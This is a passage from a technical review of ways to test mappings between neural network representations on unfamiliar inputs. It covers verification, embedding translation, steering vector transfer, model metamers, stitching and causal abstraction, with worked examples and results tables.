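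Finding collisions is no easier in deeper networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how to add an input to any ReLU network with one output so that the new network has a collision exactly when the original output is positive for some input. Finding collisions is therefore at least as hard as finding a positive output.

The mapping problem is at least this hard, because when B's representation is the input itself, a mapping from A to B exists exactly when A has no collisions. These are all worst-case results, so the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network in a small region.

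### Newer verification methods

Most research on neural network verification concerns a different property, usually that small changes to one input can't change a classifier's answer. The closest recent work to the mapping problem is *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which verifies that whenever two inputs in a region differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their outputs differ by at most some limit. This is the tolerance problem above in the special case where A's representation is the input itself.

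The SABRE program tracks the difference between a unit's values on the two inputs. It branches on whether this difference is positive or negative, whereas the usual approach branches on whether a single unit is on or off. The tests covered 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An earlier method that makes one approximate calculation without branching resolved 115 problems, and SABRE resolved another 204. On one set of image networks, branching on single units did better, resolving up to 31 additional problems compared with SABRE's 23.

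The largest of these networks has about 150 times as many neurons as the Van der Pol network has hidden units, but the regions are tiny. In the image problems, no pixel could move more than 12/256 of its range from the starting picture. SABRE is also *incomplete*, meaning that it may fail to prove a true statement. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which complete verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones use faster approximations but sometimes reach no answer.

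General-purpose verifiers could also handle the mapping problem. The researcher would combine two copies of each network into one large network that takes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outputs the differences in A and in B. The verifier would search for a pair of inputs that differ by less than $\delta$ in A and by more than a chosen limit in B. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the leading programs in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds and combines them with branch and bound. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

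It also supports tanh and sigmoid units, and the method of Cui and colleagues can't easily be extended to these. This matters because most of the networks in the 2020 mapping experiments used tanh. But verifying a smooth network is at least as hard as verifying a ReLU network, and combining four copies makes any problem much larger. It is an open question how well these programs would work on such a problem.

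Pruned networks allow a shortcut if pruning has barely changed their outputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (*Revisiting Differential Verification*, 2024) use the differences between an original network and its pruned version to prove that the two behave equivalently. A proof that their outputs never differ by more than some small amount also shows that the identity is a good mapping between them. This method wouldn't detect a more complicated relation, such as one network's outputs being a rotated version of the other's.

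Reusing work across several versions of one network, as in the Van der Pol experiment, can also save time. *MUC-G4* (2025) applies parts of the proof for an original network to compressed versions. Many of these parts remained valid for quantized networks, which store their weights with less precision. Pruning changed the pattern of active units more, so the reused parts helped less and the search required more computation.

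## Testing mappings between large pretrained networks

No solver can check every input to a network with billions of weights, so for large models researchers have to search for breakdowns by testing individual inputs. They can test a mapping on data increasingly different from the data used to fit it, or construct inputs designed to make it fail. They can also compare where several networks place an input among familiar examples, which doesn't require the mapping. Researchers can find breakdowns in any of these ways, but finding none doesn't prove that the mapping works.

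### Moving away from the fitting set

In a graded-shift test, the researcher fits a mapping on one dataset and tests it on held-out inputs from that dataset, then on datasets that resemble it less and less. On each new dataset, they also fit a fresh mapping of the same form on part of the data and test it on the rest. They judge how well the original mapping carries over by comparing its error with the fresh mapping's, which shows how well a mapping of that form could have done there.

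Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test without the refits in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, translates between text-embedding models. These models turn a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

Unusually, vec2vec needs no matched pairs. Small networks carry each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into either model's coordinates. During training, a separate network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. Three further penalties apply:

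- A vector that goes into the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

None of these shows whether the translation of a particular passage is correct. The method relies on the two models' clouds of vectors having shapes similar enough to align well in only one way.

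For each pair of models, the fitting set was a million short passages per model, with none in common, from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Jha and colleagues then tested the translators on other passages from the same collection, on 800 tweets, and on 8,192 hospital records. For each translated vector, they ranked the target model's vectors by cosine similarity and checked whether the vector for the right text came first. Averaging their results over all 20 ordered pairs of five models gives:

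| Test texts | Texts to choose from | Cosine similarity to the right vector | Right text ranked first | Range over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0.83 | 96% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.80 | 94% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.79 | 35% | 1–100% |

The tweets were an easier test because there were only a tenth as many texts to choose from. On medical records, the share of correct matches fell in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the cosine similarity hardly changed.

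Cosine similarity is misleading here because medical records resemble each other, so a translator that returned the same typical record every time would still score well. One baseline in the paper, a matching algorithm that is given all the target vectors and blends them into an answer for each input, nearly does this. When it translated medical records from the Granite model to GTE, its cosine similarity was 0.92, but the right record's average rank was 3,808, hardly better than the 4,096 expected by chance. vec2vec had a much better average rank, 346, but a cosine similarity of only 0.85. Subtracting the average target vector before computing the cosine would remove most of this effect.

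Three of the models (GTE, E5 and Stella) started from BERT, and their vectors are similar enough to compare without any translation. This makes it possible to tell why some of the translations failed:

| Medical records | Translated: right record first | Untranslated: right record first | Translated: cosine | Untranslated: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 | 54% | 98% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| E5 to GTE | 60% | 98% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
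| E5 to Stella | 46% | 86% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Stella to E5 | 51% | 59% | 0.85 | 0.35 |

For GTE and E5, the vectors identify almost every record when left unchanged, so they contain the necessary information and even this very simple mapping preserves it. The translator loses that information, so its failure is a wrong extrapolation rather than a collision. In every row, cosine similarity is higher for whichever option identifies fewer records.

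Untranslated vectors from models with different starting points match no better than chance, so they don't provide a useful baseline for the translator. The translator from GTR to E5 scored 84% on Natural Questions but 1% on medical records. The two models may represent medical text in incompatible ways, or the translator may extrapolate badly. Fitting a new translator on medical records would help distinguish these explanations, but Jha and colleagues didn't do this.

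The vec2vec paper concludes that the method is robust to inputs that are sometimes far out of distribution. The results on tweets support this, and so do the results on medical records if only the general topic matters. Another test took the ten disease descriptions closest to each translated record and checked whether at least one was correct. This is a fair test of "general topic" as I read the term, but the success rate averaged only 30% over the 20 pairs, compared with 76–100% when one model embedded both the records and the descriptions. In all six pairs of BERT-based models, untranslated vectors did better than translated ones.

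The result may also depend on the training run. For models with different starting points, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% correct matches on Natural Questions within a fixed number of passes, and the published figures come from the best of several runs. Two translators that work on familiar text could therefore extrapolate differently. Medical records also differ from Wikipedia in vocabulary, style and probably length. Testing on a graded series of texts that changed one of these at a time would show which makes the translation worse.

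### Steering vectors and probes

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map links the representations of any two language models that share training data and a tokenizer (the procedure that splits text into pieces). They limit the hypothesis to inputs with the same coverage as the training data, so it does not apply to unfamiliar inputs.

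Their reasoning also suggests where such a map would fail. Suppose a shared set of features gives each input $x$ a vector $u(x)$, and each model keeps a linear projection of it:

$$h_A = P_A^\top u(x) + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B^\top u(x) + b_B.$$

The proposed mapping, $M = P_B^\top (P_A^\top)^{+}$, reconstructs $u(x)$ from A and then projects it into B. But A's projection discards some directions of $u(x)$, and the pseudoinverse can't restore them. The mapping is exact only if B discards them too or if the inputs never vary along them. An unfamiliar input could vary along such a direction even if no training input did. The mapping also fails if the two models activate the same feature with different strengths.

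Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps between models of different sizes and used them to transfer steering vectors. In one example, a vector that promotes talk of dogs was mapped from Gemma-2B to the larger Gemma-9B, which then continued an unrelated passage with a dog-catcher and fleas. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for refusing harmful requests and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

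These successes reveal less about unfamiliar inputs than they might seem to. For an affine mapping $T(h) = Mh + c$ and a steering vector $v$,

$$T(h+v) - T(h) = Mv.$$

The activation $h$ cancels, so the transferred vector is the same for every prompt, and the mapping never has to translate the new prompt's activations. Successful steering on an unusual prompt shows that the target model still responds to $Mv$ there, but the mapping could translate that prompt's activations badly.

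Transferring a probe is more demanding because the mapping has to translate the activations of every new input. The movie-review mapping described earlier successfully transferred a probe for sentiment but not one for jailbreaking. A graded test of a transferred probe should also run the target model's own probe on the same texts, since that probe may perform worse on them too.

### From a network to a brain

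Neuroscientists fit similar mappings from vision networks to the brain. They show a monkey a set of pictures, record neurons in its visual cortex, and predict each neuron's response as a weighted sum of a network's activations. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested how well these predictions generalize to unfamiliar kinds of pictures, using networks with different architectures and training.

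None of the common tests of out-of-distribution object recognition, which measure a network's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, predicted how well the network's mapping to neurons would generalise. Mappings from networks trained to resist adversarial images often generalised much better, but how well a network resisted those images did not predict how well its mapping generalised.

A mapping to a brain is harder to test than a mapping to a second network. A neuron responds differently each time the monkey sees the same picture, so even a perfect mapping leaves some error. Researchers can estimate this error by repeating pictures, but they have to repeat the unfamiliar ones too, because the noise may differ for them. Refitting also requires recordings for enough unfamiliar pictures to fit and test a new mapping.

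### Building inputs that expose a failure

Existing datasets may not contain the inputs on which a mapping fails. For images and sounds, a researcher can construct them. To find a near-collision in A, start from random noise and adjust it until A represents it like a chosen natural input $x$:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\ \|f_A(z) - f_A(x)\|^2.$$

The next step is to run both inputs, which A represents almost identically, through B. If B's representations differ by a distance $D$, any mapping from A to B is wrong by at least $D/2$ on one of the inputs, unless it is steep enough to amplify the small difference left in A.

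This version of the collision search takes less compute than the one that gives a certified radius in small networks, but its optimiser may miss collisions.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such inputs *model metamers* in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between artificial and biological neural networks*. They constructed metamers for many vision and hearing networks and asked people to identify them. Metamers that a network's late layers represented like ordinary pictures or speech were often completely unrecognisable to people. Changes to the networks' training made the metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap between people and networks.

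Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The metamers that other networks could recognise were generally the ones that people could recognise too. They infer that each network ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network. A mapping from a late layer of one network to another network would have collisions on inputs that differ only in these ways.

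A year earlier, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) had turned the same construction into a score called STIR, in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They take a set of inputs $X$, construct a set $X'$ that A represents in nearly the same way, and measure how similar B's representations of the two sets are:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(B \mid A) = \mathrm{CKA}\big(f_B(X),\, f_B(X')\big), \qquad f_A(X') \approx f_A(X).$$

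Ordinary CKA between two networks is symmetric, but this score depends on which network the inputs are constructed to match in. In the earlier example of the turning object with a dimmable lamp, A registers only the angle, while B registers both angle and brightness. Inputs constructed to match in A can have any brightness, so B represents them differently. Inputs constructed to match in B have the same angle and brightness, so they also match in A. The two scores differ because a mapping exists from B to A but not from A to B.

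In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) optimised images to make two classifiers confidently give different answers, such as a 3 and a 7, and then asked people what they saw. The classifiers mostly agree on ordinary digits, so those images can't show which one is more like a person. On a controversial image, at least one classifier must differ from the person. Generative models, which learn what images of each class look like, predicted people's answers best.

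A disagreement between the classifiers becomes a collision if the first gives the controversial image the same output as an ordinary 3. The second classifier labels the controversial image a 7 and the ordinary one a 3, so no mapping from the first classifier's outputs to the second's could be correct for both images.

More recently, Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted stitching layers on such constructed inputs, in the test described earlier.

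As with that test, a mapping can fail on constructed images and still work on every real photograph. Limiting how far $x'$ may move from a natural image makes the test more relevant but makes collisions harder to find. Collisions are even harder to find in text because the optimiser can't change a word slightly, so it is often easier to search existing data for pairs that one network treats as similar and the other doesn't.

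### Comparing neighbours without a mapping

*Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates whether the representation of a single input is reliable, without fitting anything. The method runs the input through several networks, finds the familiar reference inputs closest to it in each one, and measures how much these sets of neighbors overlap. The representation is more likely to be reliable if the networks place the input near the same references. Because the method compares networks through shared references, it doesn't need a mapping to align their coordinates.

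The lists of closest references can overlap completely even where a mapping fails. In the invented example, A's feature is $x$ and B's is $-(x-0.25)^2$, and we can take 1,000 reference inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $0$. For any new input from 0 to 0.5, the closest references in both networks are the ones next to 0, so the lists are identical. But the mapping from B to A is wrong for every input between 0.25 and 0.5. At $x = 0.6$, A's closest references are still next to 0, while B's are around $-0.1$, and the lists of ten no longer overlap. The check detects the breakdown late because every input has some nearest reference, however far away it is. Also recording the distance to that reference would help.

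Agreement also varies among familiar inputs. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) sorted common English words by frequency and measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between language models and text-embedding models, in groups of 500 words. The overlap fell steadily as the words became rarer, and the decline was nearly linear in $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. It persisted when they used only words that are a single token in every model, and when they used only one part of speech.

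They explain this by modeling a representation as the sum of the input's attributes and noise from learning on limited data. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so on this account a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. A mapping between two networks can't predict the part of this noise that is specific to B, so some of its error on rare inputs would remain even after a refit, although those inputs are well within the training distribution. The models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and models with more training data tended to agree more, so the effect may be weaker in the largest systems.

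Bangachev and colleagues also remark that one can hardly expect any alignment on inputs far out of distribution, and that other researchers have used this idea to build detectors of unfamiliar input. They cite Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*. That detector works rather differently from a comparison of independent networks. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. If $i$ is a picture's vector, $t_k$ are the vectors for the names of familiar classes, and $\tilde t_m$ are the vectors for a list of unrelated labels, the score is

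$$S = \frac{\sum_k e^{\,i\cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,i\cdot t_k/\tau} + \sum_m e^{\,i\cdot \tilde t_m/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much the closest labels dominate. A low score means that the picture is closer to the unrelated labels than to the familiar ones. Kim and Hwang fine-tuned both encoders to bring familiar pictures and their class names closer together, which made the unrelated labels easier to distinguish.

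The table shows how many unfamiliar pictures pass the threshold when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, which come from ImageNet. The image-only detector is a fine-tuned version of CLIP's image encoder that doesn't use text.

| Detector | Clearly different pictures accepted | Similar-looking new classes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with unrelated labels, no fine-tuning | 26.1% | 75.9% |
| Kim and Hwang's fine-tuning | 15.3% | 56.3% |
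| Image-only fine-tuning | 35.6% | 54.8% |

Text helps most with pictures that are obviously unfamiliar. When new classes look similar to familiar ones, all three detectors accept more than half of the images. A detector for broken mappings would need separately trained networks to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. These results don't show whether they do, because the two encoders were trained to agree with each other.

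### Can a linear map join vision and language?

The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) is that sufficiently capable networks converge on equivalent representations, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue against a strong version of this hypothesis in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026). Whether representations converge matters in practice because many vision-language models join a vision network to a language model with a small adapter.

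They represent each concept by one vector in each network. A picture network's vector for "king", for example, is the average over several pictures of kings. Write $v_i$ for the concept vectors in the source network and $w_i$ for those in the target. A linear map $T$ with $T(v_i) = w_i$ for every concept exists exactly when, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

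If $T$ exists, applying it to the first sum gives the second, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because we can choose linearly independent source vectors that span the rest and define $T$ by sending each to its partner. The condition then guarantees that $T$ sends every other source vector to its partner too. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the source, the same must hold in the target.

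Analogies are a convenient way to test whether a linear map preserves concepts. "King is to queen as man is to woman" holds exactly if king minus queen equals man minus woman. Gideoni and colleagues took a standard set of word analogies and collected five to ten pictures for each concept, which gave 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For each analogy, they computed the fourth concept from the other three and checked whether the correct one was among the ten closest to the result. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%. They conclude that no linear map preserves the concepts.

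That conclusion is too strong in two ways. First, the condition only requires relations in the source to hold in the target, not the reverse. Analogies that hold in text but not in pictures are therefore evidence against a linear map from text to pictures. Adapters in vision-language models map pictures to text, so the missing analogies don't prevent them from being linear.

In one of the paper's examples, four concepts have the vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one network and $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,2)$ in the other. No linear map goes from the first network to the second, because a linear map that sends 1 to $(1,1)$ must send 4 to $(4,4)$, not $(4,2)$. Dropping the second number gives a linear map in the other direction.

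The condition also concerns exact relations, but real analogies are approximate. With 746 concepts and 768 numbers per vector, a common size for vision networks, the concept vectors will generally be linearly independent, so no exact relation holds among them. A linear map can then fit every concept perfectly, though it may be useless for a new concept. Approximate relations still limit how stable the map can be. If a combination of concepts has length $\varepsilon$ in the source and $\delta$ in the target, the map must stretch some direction by at least $\delta/\varepsilon$. For example, an analogy that is off by 0.1 in the source and by 1 in the target requires a stretch of ten, which makes the map unstable but doesn't prove that no map exists.

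Gideoni and colleagues also compared the similarities between photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned pictures, with the similarities between their captions. If every pair of concepts has the same cosine similarity in two networks, a rotation or reflection can map one network's representations onto the other's. No distance-preserving map can do this if any pair's similarity differs. Two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of 0.44. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs had a similarity of $-0.06$. The photograph and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

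The typical difference was 0.05 between two text models, 0.07 between two vision networks from the same family, and 0.17 between a vision network and a text model. But it was 0.55 between that vision network and CLIP's image encoder, even though both take photographs as input. Something other than the difference between pictures and words therefore strongly affects the measure. One likely cause is a large component shared by all of CLIP's vectors, which raises every similarity. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting each model's average vector increased neighbour overlap for every pair they tested, so repeating the comparison after this step would help test that explanation. An affine map could still relate two models whose similarities differ.

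The researchers argue more broadly that no adapter, linear or not, can recover information missing from its input. It can't recover a shade from the word "green", for example, because the word doesn't specify one. They expect this kind of misalignment to persist at any scale because it comes from the data. This is a collision in the source, and the argument is convincing for mappings from text to pictures. From pictures to text, it applies only to what a caption contains and the picture doesn't, such as the name of a country.

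### A predicted failure on held-out concepts

The strongest evidence on the direction from pictures to text comes from an experiment by Gideoni and colleagues. They reasoned that if vision and language shared enough structure, an adapter should work for concepts missing from its fitting set, just as linear maps between English and Spanish word vectors can translate words absent from their training data. Without shared structure, the adapter would act more like a dictionary and fail on missing entries.

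One experiment joined a frozen image classifier to the small language model GPT-2, using captioned photographs with every example of five concepts removed: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. An example was removed if its caption named one of the concepts or if CLIP matched its picture to one. The classifier had learned all five as ImageNet classes. One version of the combined model writes captions, and another picks the best description from 1,000, one for each ImageNet class. A larger experiment used LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, and 15 concepts, removed five at a time. Each figure is the share of about 100 pictures per concept for which the model named or chose the concept.

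| Model | Concepts removed from the paired data | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a description, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writing a caption, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The prediction was correct by a wide margin. More flexible adapters did not help in the small captioning model, where a nonlinear network scored 2.0% and an attention layer 2.2%. LLaVA's language model could still answer questions about the missing concepts after training, so training had not erased that information.

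The wrong descriptions were often plausible enough that a user who saw only the text would have little reason to suspect a fault. LLaVA described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe" and another as a giraffe. It called a pizza a large round pie with a crust. Some visual information clearly got through, including the stripes, but the adapter mapped it to the wrong word or to a paraphrase.

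The last column shows the same kind of adapter succeeding once its training data includes the concepts, so it serves as a comparison with a refit. Very little data may be enough. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 captions that spelled "tooth brush" as two words, and training on them made LLaVA detect toothbrushes much more often. Other examples that got past the filter may also explain part of LLaVA's 21.5%, since a stricter picture filter roughly halved its scores. LLaVA still scored 19.6% when told to name only the main object, so it wasn't just guessing from context, such as listing a toothbrush because the picture showed a bathroom.

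Any adapter might do badly on a concept it has never seen, even between very similar networks, so running the same experiment between two vision networks, or between two language models, would show how much of the failure comes from mapping pictures to words. The small experiments also involve only five concepts, and accuracy varied so much between concepts that the 95% interval for the captioning model with all the data runs from 58% to 99%.

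Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between vision and language networks is related to known weaknesses of vision-language models. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision networks of the same architecture, and measured each network's similarity to the language model by mutual nearest neighbours. Versions with higher similarity tended to do better on four tests where such models often fail, including counting the legs of a three-legged chicken and tracing lines on a simple subway map. On two tests that mainly require reasoning, the correlation was close to zero, which makes it less likely that some vision networks were just better overall. However, 26 of the 37 were fine-tuned versions of standard networks, many of them for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or guessing ages, which could have lowered both the similarity and the test scores. The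 researchers say they have not yet shown that improving the alignment would reduce the failures.

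## Deciding what a breakdown shows

When a mapping from network A to network B fails on unfamiliar inputs, the cause may be the mapping's formula, information that A has lost, or a real difference in how the two networks represent those inputs. Fitting a second mapping on the inputs where the first one failed distinguishes many of these cases. Comparing against baselines and limiting the mapping's flexibility help with the rest. These methods can't determine which network is right about the unfamiliar inputs, because that requires knowing the correct answers.

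### The refit test

A *refit test* involves fitting and testing a fresh mapping, as in the graded-shift test, on new inputs from the region where the original mapping failed, once from A to B and once from B to A. The error in each direction is then compared with how much the target representation varies in that region. Fitting another mapping on the same number of familiar pairs also helps, since a small sample can make any fit look bad.

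In the invented example with one input, A's feature is $x$ and B's is $-(x-0.25)^2$. Straight lines fitted on inputs between $-1$ and $0$ predict badly between $0.5$ and $1$. But new lines fitted between $0.5$ and $1$ explain 98% of the variance in both directions, so the two features still correspond within that region.

From A to B, the old line had only extrapolated wrongly, since the formula for B's feature holds for every $x$. From B to A, the refit succeeds despite a collision. Every value that B's feature takes for $x$ between $0.5$ and $1$ also occurs for $x$ between $-0.5$ and $0$. A *joint refit*, on the original fitting set and the new region together, shows the collision. If the sample covers both regions equally densely, the best possible function of B's feature returns $0.25$ for all the shared values, halfway between the two candidates, with a typical error of 0.52.

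A joint refit can also fail because the formula is too rigid. For example, a quadratic from A to B can fit both regions exactly even when no straight line fits both well. Searching for near-collisions with one input from each region can distinguish a rigid formula from a collision.

| Result on the unfamiliar inputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fresh and joint mappings work in both directions | The old formula extrapolated wrongly |
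| Fresh mappings work, but the joint mapping from B to A fails | B gives some unfamiliar inputs the same representation as familiar ones |
| Fresh mapping fails from A to B and works from B to A | A has discarded something that B keeps |
| Fresh mappings fail in both directions | Each network keeps something that the other has discarded |

A failed refit is evidence of lost information only if the formula is flexible enough, the sample large enough and the activations precise enough to rule out an instability.

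In the missing-concepts experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, training the adapter on all the data was close to a joint refit. The adapter trained this way succeeded, so the picture network must have kept enough information to recognise the concepts.

### Baselines

The simplest baseline is to map A to itself, because the correct mapping is the identity for every input. A least-squares fit can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, because it drops any direction in which the fitting inputs never vary. If the mapping from A to B fails only about as badly as the mapping from A to itself, the failure isn't evidence that the networks differ.

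*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) measured failures of this kind in small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict the type of each closing bracket. A transformer's attention layer decides which earlier symbols to use by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The researchers kept only the strongest few directions of these vectors in the second layer, which amounts to mapping the vectors to themselves through a narrow linear bottleneck.

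With four directions left, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers.

A different simplification erred in the other direction. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring symbol, the network closely matched the original on familiar patterns and on unfamiliar patterns of familiar depth. On deeper nesting, it did slightly better than the original, which scored about 75%. A simplified network can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

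Simplified versions of larger transformers trained on Java code matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but equally well on more deeply nested Java. Agreement fell most for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head, which apparently helps copy such words, reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

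Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might close some of these gaps. They also point out that a network may represent a feature weakly even though it needs that feature to generalise. A method that keeps only the strongest directions could then discard the feature even if unfamiliar inputs were included.

Self-mapping also helps interpret differences between the two directions of a mapping. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together small language models that used either GELU or SoLU, an activation function designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Feeding GELU activations into a SoLU model increased the loss less than feeding SoLU activations into a GELU model. This suggests that GELU representations contain more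 of the information the task needs.

But stitching a SoLU model to itself also degraded performance less than stitching a GELU model to itself. The ideal stitching layer would cause no degradation in either case, so SoLU models must be easier to stitch, which could explain part of the asymmetry. It can't explain everything, because stitching the two kinds of model together degraded performance more in both directions than stitching a GELU model to itself.

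Another useful baseline is a mapping between two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. If this mapping breaks down as badly as the one under study, there is no reason to attribute the breakdown to a difference in architecture or data.

Fitting a second mapping from an untrained version of A shows how much of the original mapping's success doesn't depend on what A learned. Suppose the mapping from trained A explains 90% of the variance in B's activations on familiar inputs and 50% on unfamiliar ones, while the mapping from untrained A explains 60% and 50%. A's training then contributed nothing to the 50% explained on unfamiliar inputs, even though that figure looks like partial success.

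### How much freedom the mapping has

A flexible enough mapping can match almost anything on its fitting set. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this for mappings between a network and an algorithm, meaning a series of steps with named intermediate values. In one task, for example, the network receives two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. An algorithm can solve this by recording whether each pair matches and then comparing the two records.

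To test whether a network works this way, researchers fit an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of the coordinates to each intermediate value in the algorithm and then proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply $\phi$ to the activations from both runs.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to one intermediate value from the second run into the first.
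3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish the first run.
4. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

If the theorem's five conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map perfectly matches the algorithm to the network. It must be possible to list all the inputs, as it is for strings of text. Every layer must give each input its own activations, and every possible output must be reachable from some activations in each layer. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers, and the network must solve the task. Roughly, if the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and then produce activations that lead to the required answer.

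In practice, flexible maps matched even networks that couldn't do the task they were tested on. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on naming the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. A nonlinear map reached a 100% match on untrained models. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match at every stage, including before training. The match from linear maps followed the model's own accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

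If network A gives every input a different representation, an unrestricted mapping from A's representations to network B's exists whatever B has learned, so the existence of such a mapping is no evidence that the networks share structure.

Testing on unseen inputs makes the result informative again if they differ enough from the fitting set. The alignment maps generalised to ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the fitting sentences, a failure that a random split would have missed.

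*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the method on similar grounds. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some alignment map exists, but argues that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces correctly, apparently by checking each pair for sameness. If that explanation is right, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original test hadn't established a general grasp of sameness.

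Allowing only linear maps, a common precaution, isn't enough on its own. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps, even rotations, can fit spurious features by using a neuron that plays no causal role in the network.

A very flexible mapping that works on its fitting set but fails elsewhere may have memorised that set, so its failure is weak evidence of a collision. It helps to fit mappings ranging from very rigid to very flexible, using both the trained network A and an untrained version of it as the source for each. The most informative mapping is one that works well from the trained network and poorly from the untrained one.

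### Agreement and correctness

Two networks can agree and both be wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give an early example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

Every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs of the usual kind, and any two networks agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that use the same words with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

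This second test has only two possible answers, so the worst and best networks gave the same answer on just 33.8% of the swapped pairs. Two networks that both scored 0% would give the same answer on every pair, so the identity would map one network's answers perfectly to the other's. Even on the standard test, all 100 networks were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 examples. Some of those examples arguably have incorrect labels, but others require basic knowledge, such as what nodding is.

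Brown and colleagues later stitched these networks together, joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another. They used the ten networks that did best on examples with overlapping words and the ten that did worst. They used no adapter because all the networks came from the same pretrained BERT. On ordinary sentences, joining two networks from the same group barely lowered accuracy. Joining networks from different groups lowered accuracy significantly when the join was in the last quarter of the layers.

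Stitching on familiar inputs therefore revealed a difference between the networks that mattered on unfamiliar ones. But stitching two poor networks together worked as well as stitching two good ones, so the stitching results alone could not have shown which group was better. Even the good group reached only about 50% on the difficult examples. Since the researchers didn't fit a mapping, the drop in accuracy shows that the networks' coordinates differed, but not necessarily that their information did.

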